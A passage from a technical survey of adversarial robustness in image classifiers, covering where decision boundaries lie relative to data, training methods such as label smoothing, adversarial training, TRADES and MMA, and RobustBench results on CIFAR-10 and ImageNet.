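CIFAR-10 is the only dataset for which both measured ratios exceed the random value, as they would if networks preferred directions off the surface. For digits and ImageNet, directions along the surface were more useful to the attacker than random ones. Shamir and colleagues suggest that digits are an exception because a linear classifier can separate them fairly well. The approximation of the surface is also rough. They report an average distance of 7.9 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, about 26 times the distance to an adversarial example.

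Yannic Kilcher (2021) disagreed with the model in a video review of *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* and published replication code. Shamir and colleagues list one major open problem: why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design and different training data.

*On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* describes training that aligns a network's gradients, the directions in which its output changes fastest, with the main variations in the data. This made the networks more robust against gradient-based attacks, which gives some support to the idea that steep changes off the surface cause fragility. Other kinds of attack might still succeed.

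Richardson and Weiss's results suggest that the thin surface does not fully explain why a boundary lies close to the data. Their images also lie close to a thin surface, yet the RBF machine's boundary was well away from them. A thin surface allows a boundary to lie close to the data, but the training method determines whether it does.

### Margins at different image frequencies

Another way to locate the boundary is to measure its distance in chosen directions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, divided images into frequency bands. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies represent fine detail. They searched each band for the smallest change that changed the predicted label.

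The first experiment tested networks on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried information about the label. The median margin was 2.5 in the informative direction and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. The network had placed its boundary across the informative direction, and changes in the other directions had little effect on its classifications.

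Networks trained on handwritten digits and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and much larger ones at high frequencies. For CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across frequencies. To check whether the data or the network's design caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. For digits and ImageNet, the pattern largely reversed, so it depends on which frequencies carry useful information in the data.

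They then removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping 16 of the 32 frequencies in each direction. A network trained on these filtered images had very large margins at the missing frequencies. It still classified 89.7 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.0 per cent for a network trained on ordinary images. The network trained on ordinary images classified only 27.5 per cent of filtered images correctly, because removing the fine detail pushed most images across its boundaries at high frequencies.

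This result is difficult to reconcile with a simple version of the dimpled manifold model. The filter removes all data variation from 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, and the boundary moved far from the images in those directions, whereas under the model it should stay close. Even a network already trained on ordinary images lost its high-frequency boundaries after a few more passes through filtered ones.

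The positions of the data may explain some of the difference. In a fully connected first layer, gradient descent changes the weights only along directions in which the training inputs have a nonzero component. Shamir and colleagues placed their flat sheet at a height of 0.5, so training could adjust the weights in the vertical direction. The filtered images, however, have components of exactly zero at the missing frequencies. The classes on the sheet also alternated, which made the extra dimension useful for separating them with a gently bending boundary. The frequency measurements do not rule out a boundary that stays close to the data in other directions, since a low-frequency change can also move an image off the surface of natural images.

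### How much of the image space each class occupies

The density ρ is zero for inputs that never occur, but a classifier labels those too. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies how far each class extends into this empty part of the input space. It defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9.

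To sample this set, they started from images of random noise and altered each one step by step until the probability of the class passed 0.9. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images occupy, mainly with the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the images along the j-th of their main directions. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

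The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8 per cent standard accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for the photographs in a single class. A second estimator, which compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. For an ImageNet network, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

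CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP matched closely with a description of a bedroom, and others that it matched with a string of random letters. Both sets looked like noise and had participation ratios above 135,000.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension tended to be lower in those with higher robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the set for "deer" had a participation ratio of 80, and samples from it looked like deer. In one with 43 per cent, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and the samples were unrecognisable.

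A simple model suggests why the dimension should matter. Suppose the set for a class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in an image space with D dimensions, and both its centre and a starting image are random. The squared difference between the two averages 1/6 per dimension. The ellipsoid can reduce the difference only along its own d directions, so the others contribute

(D − d) / 6

to the expected squared distance. With D = 3,072, this is 509 for d = 20, almost as much as between two random images. For d = 3,060 it is only 2. A further term depends on the ellipsoid's size. With the sizes that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

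The model reproduces the trend but not the scale of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, whereas the largest change permitted under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of only 1.7. In the trained networks, the squared distance from random noise to the set fell from about 600 for the lowest dimensions to almost zero for the highest. For one class, trucks, Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances from photographs of other classes. These were slightly shorter than the distances from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks.

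If the boundaries of a fragile and a robust network both run through empty space, the density at the boundary can't be used to distinguish the networks, but the extent of each class in that space can. These findings also suggest why an attacker can often alter an image so that the network assigns it to any class they choose. If the set for every class extends in almost every direction, each set can pass close to every image.

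The size of the contrast with photographs is less convincing than the trend across networks. Random noise starts with a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the altered images are still mostly noise, so their ratio stays near 3,072 whatever the shape of the set. The sampling method therefore creates part of the link between high dimension and short distance. The photographs are also only a sample of the images people would recognise. A cat is still recognisable with faint noise in every pixel, so the full set of images that people would call cats also extends in all 3,072 directions. A high dimension also doesn't imply a large volume, since a set can extend in every direction and still be thin.

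Salvatore and colleagues used the same basic procedure for every network, so the ranking by dimension is better evidence than the gap between 3,060 and 10. The ranking is still a correlation, however, and nobody had trained these networks specifically to reduce the dimension, so the comparison does not show whether reducing it would make a network robust.

### Where few examples determine the boundary

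Schneider raises a different objection, arguing that overfitting is likely when the boundary lies in a sparse region because a few training examples determine its position there.

For a single measurement, with n training examples and density ρ, neighbouring examples are about 1/(nρ) apart. For 1,000 seeds, that is 0.004 mm where ρ is 0.25 per millimetre and 0.4 mm where ρ is 0.0025. If one neighbour is wheat and the next is rye, any threshold between them fits the training data equally well, so its position is a hundred times less certain in the sparse region. But in both cases, only about ρ × 1/(nρ) = 1/n of future seeds fall between the two neighbours. A misplaced threshold therefore lowers standard accuracy very little, even if it has moved within the attacker's reach of a dense clump, and ordinary training does little to correct it.

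Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that a few training examples can change where a real network places its boundary. They replaced 100 of the CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels and continued training. Standard accuracy stayed at 90 per cent. Around those 100 images, the boundary moved much further away in the direction of the original attack, but it changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images.

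Evidence about confidence supports the same conclusion. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 504 ImageNet networks were equally accurate in sparse and dense regions when they reported similar confidence. It measured density by the average distance to an image's ten nearest neighbours in latent space and compared images from the densest and sparsest fifths. Accuracy differed significantly between the two groups in over 80 per cent of the networks, and most networks were less accurate on the images from sparse regions.

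Good overall calibration can hide this. Suppose a network reports 70 per cent confidence for every image but is right 90 per cent of the time in dense regions and 50 per cent in sparse ones. If the two groups are the same size, its average confidence equals its average accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common correction that adjusts all of a network's confidence values with a single number, did not noticeably reduce the difference between regions.

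Xiong and colleagues also found that in sparse regions, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points lower on validation images than on training images, compared with 0.6 points in dense regions. The networks had fitted the training examples in sparse regions without learning a rule that worked for new images nearby, so high confidence in those regions is poor evidence that an image is far from a boundary. But Xiong and colleagues did not attack the networks, and they measured density in latent space, so their results concern ordinary errors and not margins in pixels.

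Placing the boundary in a dense region would not be better. The data would fix its position precisely, but an attacker could push many more inputs across it. In a sparse region, the examples cannot fix the boundary's position precisely, so the training method has to, as it did for Richardson and Weiss's RBF machine.

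## Training methods that move the boundary, and what they achieve

Ordinary training barely constrains where the boundary lies in a sparse region, so researchers have added loss terms that favour some positions over others. The gains they report depend heavily on the attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. The last row of the table comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks.

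| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 81.2% |
| DeepFool | 61.4% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 56.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, 1,000 steps | 56.4% |
| AutoAttack | 53.1% |

Every robust accuracy figure is an upper bound, since an attack can miss adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted radius. AutoAttack combines four attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and some only its outputs. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry and also accepts adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack, with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On this test, an ordinary network with 94.8 per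 cent standard accuracy has zero robust accuracy.

### Label smoothing

A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). The ordinary loss for an input of class y is −ln p_y, which keeps falling as the logit of the right class grows. Label smoothing takes a share α of the label away from class y and distributes it over other classes according to some weights q′. The loss becomes

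−(1 − α) ln p_y − α Σ q′_k ln p_k.

Since ln p_k equals z_k minus a term that is the same for every class, and the label shares still add up to one, this simplifies to

−ln p_y + α ( z_y − Σ q′_k z_k ).

The added term penalises the gap between the right class's logit and the others. Goibert and Dohmatob compared several choices of q′. The standard one spreads the share evenly over the wrong classes. Their "adversarial" version gives it all to the class with the lowest logit. Another gives it to the runner-up, and so penalises the gap that an attacker has to close.

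With two classes and a gap g between the correct and incorrect logits, the label-smoothing loss is ln(1 + exp(−g)) + αg, which is smallest at g = ln((1 − α)/α). For α = 0.1, the best gap is about 2.2, and larger gaps increase the loss. Goibert and Dohmatob argue that this forces the boundary into a region with few data points, because the loss is high for both very confident predictions and bad errors. They add that the margin grows, as in a support vector machine.

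The argument does not hold in general. In the earlier example with a vertical and a tilted line, 98 per cent of each class lay far from the other class and 2 per cent lay close. A linear classifier trained with label smoothing can give every point the ideal gap, and its ℓ2 margin is then 1.10 everywhere. The support vector machine's tilted line has a minimum margin of 1.12 and an average of 1.78, so smoothing does worse on both measures. Label smoothing penalises large gaps, and a large margin produces a large gap, so smoothing pulls the boundary towards the distant points.

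Goibert and Dohmatob tested small convolutional networks against BIM, an iterated ℓ∞ gradient attack similar to PGD. They compared the adversarial version of label smoothing with ordinary training and with adversarial training that used three attack steps. The table gives accuracy under attack, with α = 0.005 for handwritten digits, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for house numbers.

| Data and ε | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
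|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.2 | 11.4% | 81.3% | 94.0% |
| Digits, 0.4 | 0% | 81.1% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 1.5% | 14.0% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4 | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| House numbers, 0.05 | 11.7% | 47.0% | 41.9% |
| House numbers, 0.2 | 0% | 43.5% | 1.4% |

Smoothing added almost no training time, whereas adversarial training took at least three times as long. Smoothing also left standard accuracy roughly unchanged in most settings. On ResNet-18, a larger CIFAR-10 network, accuracy rose from 88.6 to 89.0 per cent at α = 0.1.

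But it is suspicious that the robustness figures hardly fall as the radius grows. An attacker with ε = 0.4 can turn black and white pixels into similar greys, and should do far more damage than one with ε = 0.2. The gradient attack probably failed to find adversarial examples that exist within the radius. Smoothing can flatten the loss around an input and leave a gradient attack without a useful direction, even if the boundary is still close.

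The other tests were weak too. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool had no limit on the size of the change to the input, so the remaining accuracy mostly measured how often the search failed. ResNet-18 with smoothing kept 20.5 per cent accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ordinary network. According to a footnote, the attack ran for too few iterations on this network and on the one for house numbers, and more iterations "would have broken the models".

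Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested label smoothing again in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. A network trained with it on CIFAR-10 reached up to 75 per cent accuracy under PGD. This would still be a record if the network were that robust, but adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network fooled it. The boundary was therefore within the allowed perturbation distance, and attacks that followed the smoothed network's own gradients had failed to find it.

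### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point within ε of each training input. For a linear classifier under ℓ∞, the worst point has a formula. Let W be the sum of the absolute weights and m the margin of a correctly classified input. The ordinary logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−Wm)), and the loss under attack is

ln(1 + exp(−W(m − ε))).

A classifier can lower the ordinary loss by multiplying all its weights by ten, which makes it more confident without moving the boundary. Under attack, increasing W this way raises the loss for every input with a margin m below ε, because m − ε is negative. Only a larger margin fixes the problem for these inputs.

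Suppose W is 100 and ε is 0.03. An input with a margin of 0.02 has an ordinary loss of 0.13 but a loss of 1.31 under attack, so it strongly affects where training places the boundary. The loss under attack falls to 0.31 at a margin of 0.04 and to 0.00005 at 0.13. Training therefore pushes the boundary somewhat more than ε away from the inputs and has little further effect after that. The loss under attack thus roughly tracks the susceptible mass at ε.

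There is no formula for the worst point in a deep network, so PGD has to search for it at every training step. Zhang, Yu and colleagues put the computation required at more than ten times that of ordinary training. If the search is too weak, it can miss a nearby part of the boundary, and training then won't push that part away.

On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labels 87.1 per cent of unaltered images correctly (standard accuracy) and 44.0 per cent correctly under the strongest standard attack (robust accuracy). But it makes more than twice as many errors on unaltered images as the leaderboard's undefended network.

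### The TRADES loss

Adversarial training has a single term, so it offers no direct control over how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues wanted separate control over the two parts of robust risk, the errors without an attack and the correctly classified inputs near the boundary. Neither part has a useful gradient, since both count whole inputs, and they replaced each with a smooth loss that bounds it from above. The TRADES loss is the average of

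L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f is the network's output, not just its predicted label. The first term compares the prediction with the true label y. The second compares the prediction at x with the most different prediction within ε, so it is large wherever the boundary passes close to an input. Because the second term doesn't use y, it only trains the network to predict consistently around an input it mislabels, whereas adversarial training still trains it to give the right label at every nearby point.

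The search for x′ has to start slightly away from x, because at x the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues add a little random noise to x before running PGD.

The weight 1/λ controls how strongly the loss penalizes data near the boundary. A classifier that gives every input the same output minimizes the second term, but the first term keeps training from converging to it. In the striped example, where the classes alternate at the width of the attack radius, a small 1/λ leads to the Bayes classifier and a large one leads to the constant classifier. The table shows the same tradeoff for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack.

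| 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points but adds only 6.0 under attack. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by a quarter of a point and raises accuracy under attack by 4.6. Digits are an easier problem, and their classes also lie much further apart relative to the attack radius.

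With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached the 53.1 per cent robust accuracy shown in the first table. It scored nine points higher than the network of Mądry and colleagues on robust accuracy, but 2.2 points lower on standard accuracy.

### Max-margin adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the same radius ε for every input. If ε is 0.03 and an input's margin is 0.01, the attack can end up deep inside the wrong region, and lowering the loss there does not necessarily move the closest part of the boundary. If the margin is 0.05, the attack stops short of the boundary. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proved that training with a fixed ε raises an upper bound on the margin in the first case and a lower bound in the second. They proposed raising the margin itself.

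Let ℓ(x) be the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right one. It is negative where the network is right and zero on the boundary. Let x* be the boundary point nearest to x, so that x* − x is the shortest successful change. If a training step lowers ℓ at x* by a small amount t, then x* is no longer on the boundary. To bring ℓ back up to zero, the attacker has to go further by about

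t / ‖∇ℓ(x*)‖*,

where the denominator is the steepest rate at which ℓ can rise per unit of change in the attacker's norm. If that rate is 50 and the step lowers ℓ by 0.1, the margin grows by 0.002. Reducing the loss at the shortest successful change therefore enlarges the margin, whereas reducing it at some other point may not.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) minimises, over the training set,

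- max(0, d_max − margin of x) for each input that the network classifies correctly;
- the ordinary loss for each input that it misclassifies.

The method finds x* by running PGD and then searching along the line from x to the result for the point where the label changes. The distance from x to that point is the input's own attack radius for the step, and it grows as the boundary moves away. Once the margin reaches d_max, the input stops contributing. Wu and Yu cap each margin for the same purpose.

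MMA is the most direct attempt to enlarge margins, but it has not produced the most robust networks. Its RobustBench entry has 84.4 per cent standard accuracy and 41.4 per cent robust accuracy, slightly below the network of Mądry and colleagues on both. That network is larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. MMA's objective may also explain part of the result. The benchmark counts only whether a margin exceeds 8/255, while MMA tries to enlarge every margin below d_max. If d_max is well above 8/255, much of the training is spent on inputs that are already safe from the benchmark's attack.

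### When the boundary moves too far

A larger margin helps only until the true class changes. In the earlier example, with wheat between 0 and 1 and rye between 1.2 and 2, adversarial training with ε = 0.5 would move a wheat seed from 0.9 to 1.4 and train the model to label it "wheat", although only rye has measurements in that range.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned this into an attack in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They changed images within the radius that a defence was meant to cover, so that people saw a different class but the network kept its old label. The attack succeeded even against networks with a proof of robustness, because the proof guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same, and that label was now wrong. Robust accuracy does not reveal these errors because it is measured against each image's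 original label.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) studied a milder version of the problem in *Helper-based Adversarial Training*. They found that adversarial training enlarges the margin more than necessary in some directions, which reduces accuracy. To correct this, they add a third kind of training input, the helper example. If the attack changes x by δ, the helper is x + 2δ, and its label is the wrong class that an ordinary network assigns to x + δ. Training then pushes the boundary past x + δ but keeps it short of x + 2δ.

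RobustBench entries allow a rough comparison between training with helper examples and another recipe on the same architecture, both using a million generated images. On ResNet-18, helper examples gave 86.9 per cent standard accuracy compared with 83.5, and 57.1 per cent robust accuracy compared with 56.7. On a larger network, the gains were 0.8 and 0.2 points. Helper examples therefore recover some of the accuracy that robust training loses, particularly in small networks, but not all of it.

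A robust boundary can also be in the wrong place even when it isn't too far away. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The other participants' majority answer predicted an individual's choice about 86 per cent of the time, while each of the four networks predicted it about half of the time.

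That last figure is weak evidence against the networks, because the average over the four had to be 50 per cent. On each picture the two networks gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with any given person. The figure does show that no network consistently agreed with people. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Evidently, networks that resist small changes to photographs can still differ a lot in where they place the boundary between those photographs.

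### Penalties that need no labels

Two semi-supervised learning methods directly penalise decision boundaries that pass through dense regions of the data. Both add a term to the loss that depends only on the inputs, so they can use unlabelled examples.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) introduced one of them in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. For each input, labelled or not, it adds

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ),

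where p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The attack is "virtual" because the network's own prediction stands in for the missing label. This is the penalty that *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* uses to enforce the cluster assumption, and it has almost the same form as the second term of TRADES.

The two methods search for δ differently. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, so for small δ the divergence is approximately quadratic and grows fastest along a particular direction. Virtual adversarial training estimates that direction, usually in a single step, and moves the input a distance ε along it. This takes little enough computation to use on large amounts of unlabelled data, but a determined attacker would search more thoroughly. Miyato and colleagues used the method mainly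 to improve standard accuracy when labels are scarce.

Entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004 in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, adds the average of

H(x) = −Σ p_k(x) ln p_k(x)

over the unlabelled inputs. With two classes, H is 0.69 on the boundary and close to zero where the network is confident, so data near the boundary are expensive. Suppose that the log-odds of the two classes rise at a rate c per unit of distance from a smooth boundary, and that the density changes little across the uncertain zone. Adding up H along a line perpendicular to the boundary gives π²/3c, and the whole penalty is therefore about

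(3.3 / c) × density-weighted boundary area.

The entropy penalty is the quantity that governs robustness at small radii, multiplied by a factor that the network can change. Making the network ten times as confident divides the penalty by ten without moving the boundary. The virtual adversarial penalty counters this because it increases when predictions change more abruptly near the boundary, as they do in a more confident network. Miyato and colleagues combined the two penalties. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, the error on ordinary test images fell from 11.4 per cent with the virtual adversarial penalty alone to 10.6 per cent with both.

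Entropy minimisation encourages confident predictions and label smoothing discourages them, yet supporters of each method have argued that it moves the decision boundary into low-density regions. Both methods are certain to affect confidence, but their effect on the boundary depends on the network and the data.

Other methods create the sparse region by training the network to form tight, widely separated clusters in its latent space. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, lists learning dense and well-separated representations among the techniques for improving robustness. The leaderboard has two entries of this kind, and in both, separation in latent space again did not protect against changes to the pixels. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) confines each class to its own region of the latent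 space, as far as possible from the others. Its network has a standard accuracy of 89.2 per cent and a robust accuracy of 0.3 per cent. *ClusTR* (2020), which trains for clustering, has a standard accuracy of 91.0 per cent and a robust accuracy of 0.0 per cent.

### Why robust training needs more data

Robust training produces a larger gap between training and test performance than ordinary training does. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues was far more robust on its training images than on new ones.

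*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an extreme example of how this can happen. Each input has d features. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule determines the label from them. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

- An accurate classifier only needs the sign of the last feature. Its boundary is flat and lies in a region without any data, but an attacker can reach it from every input with a change of δ.
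- A classifier that uses the rule is perfectly accurate and withstands any ℓ2 change smaller than 1.
- To learn the rule, one has to see the combinations of features individually, because the label of one combination gives no information about another.

With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the construction uses 23 features. The 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2 per cent of them. Once the attacker sets the last feature to zero, no learning method can do better than guessing on the other combinations. The average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6 per cent, although a perfect robust classifier exists and one that is accurate when there is no attack is trivial to find.

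Real images are not as arbitrary as this, because similar images usually share a label, but Prach and Lampert found a weaker form of the same pattern. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose reliably with the number of training images. They also projected the images onto directions in which the data hardly vary, and an ordinary network could still classify them well. A small attack can overwrite whatever those directions contain, so a robust network has to rely on the remaining evidence, which is harder to learn from.

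They also give an upper limit on the number of training examples needed. If some classifier is robust at a given radius for pixel values between 0 and 1, then copying the label of the nearest training example is robust at half that radius with 99 per cent accuracy, provided there are enough examples. For 3,072 pixel values and an original ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the limit has more than 900 digits. The result shows only that enough data would eventually suffice, and practical methods have to rely on the regularity of real images to get by with far fewer examples.

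### Unlabelled and generated images

Zhang, Yu and colleagues noted that the second term of TRADES (the consistency term) does not use labels, so unlabelled images could improve the estimate of how much data lies near the boundary. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied a version of this idea in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label half a million more images, and then trained a new network on both sets with a TRADES loss. Wrong labels on some of the added images do limited harm because the consistency term is valid whatever the true class.

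Later work replaced the photographs with images from generative models, which can supply any number of new examples. The next table shows RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10. Each network's name gives its depth and width, so WRN-94-16 is the largest.

| Extra training images | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES, 2019) | WRN-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Unlabelled photographs (2019) | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
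| 1 million generated (2021) | WRN-28-10 | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | WRN-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| 20 million generated (2023) | WRN-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million generated (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million generated (2024) | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The four rows from 2019 to 2023 that use the same network, WRN-28-10, are the most informative. Going from 1 million to 100 million generated images added 2.7 points of robust accuracy. The 20 million images from 2023 added another 3.9 points, despite being fewer, because a better generator produced them. Standard accuracy rose by five points at the same time. The best leaderboard entry that uses no additional images has a robust accuracy of 58.1 per cent.

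Generated images help even when the generator is trained only on CIFAR-10, the same 50,000 images available to the classifier. The generator produces plausible new images that fall between the training images. Training on each one pushes the boundary away from a place where a test image might fall and where the original images alone would not constrain the boundary.

### The leading models in 2026

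The network in the last row of the table, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, still leads for CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of 186 robust models, instead names a modified version as the leader, with a robust accuracy of 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack lowered that to 73.1 per cent, slightly below the unmodified network's accuracy.

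The leading CIFAR-10 networks are trained in mostly the same way. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, combined the TRADES loss with tens of millions of generated images, and Bartoldson and colleagues scaled this approach up. Wang and colleagues also used mild label smoothing, which fails as a defence on its own, but they did not use direct margin maximisation or entropy minimisation.

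The usual ImageNet test uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, which is half the radius used for CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues report the following figures for four strong networks. Each figure is based on 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.5 points.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
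| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

All four models were adversarially trained with a three-step PGD attack. The two best are more than twice as large as the others, and they were trained for longer and with more varied image augmentation than ResNet-101. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network on more than a billion images from the web and reached a robust accuracy of about 71 per cent, 11.4 points above the previous record. On ImageNet too, the largest gain came from more data and a bigger network, still using adversarial training.

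These networks remain less accurate on unchanged images than undefended ones. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier of any design, whereas the 2019 TRADES network was about 14.6 points less accurate. Robust models have therefore improved in both accuracy and robustness.

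More scale may not close the rest of the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the effect of network size, data and image quality on robust accuracy. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent, and that approaching that level would take an impractical amount of computing. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent. Some of these images no longer showed their original class, so at ε = 8/255 part of what the benchmark counts as failure is the problem that Tramèr and colleagues described, and a network that scored 100 per cent would have to mislabel some images.
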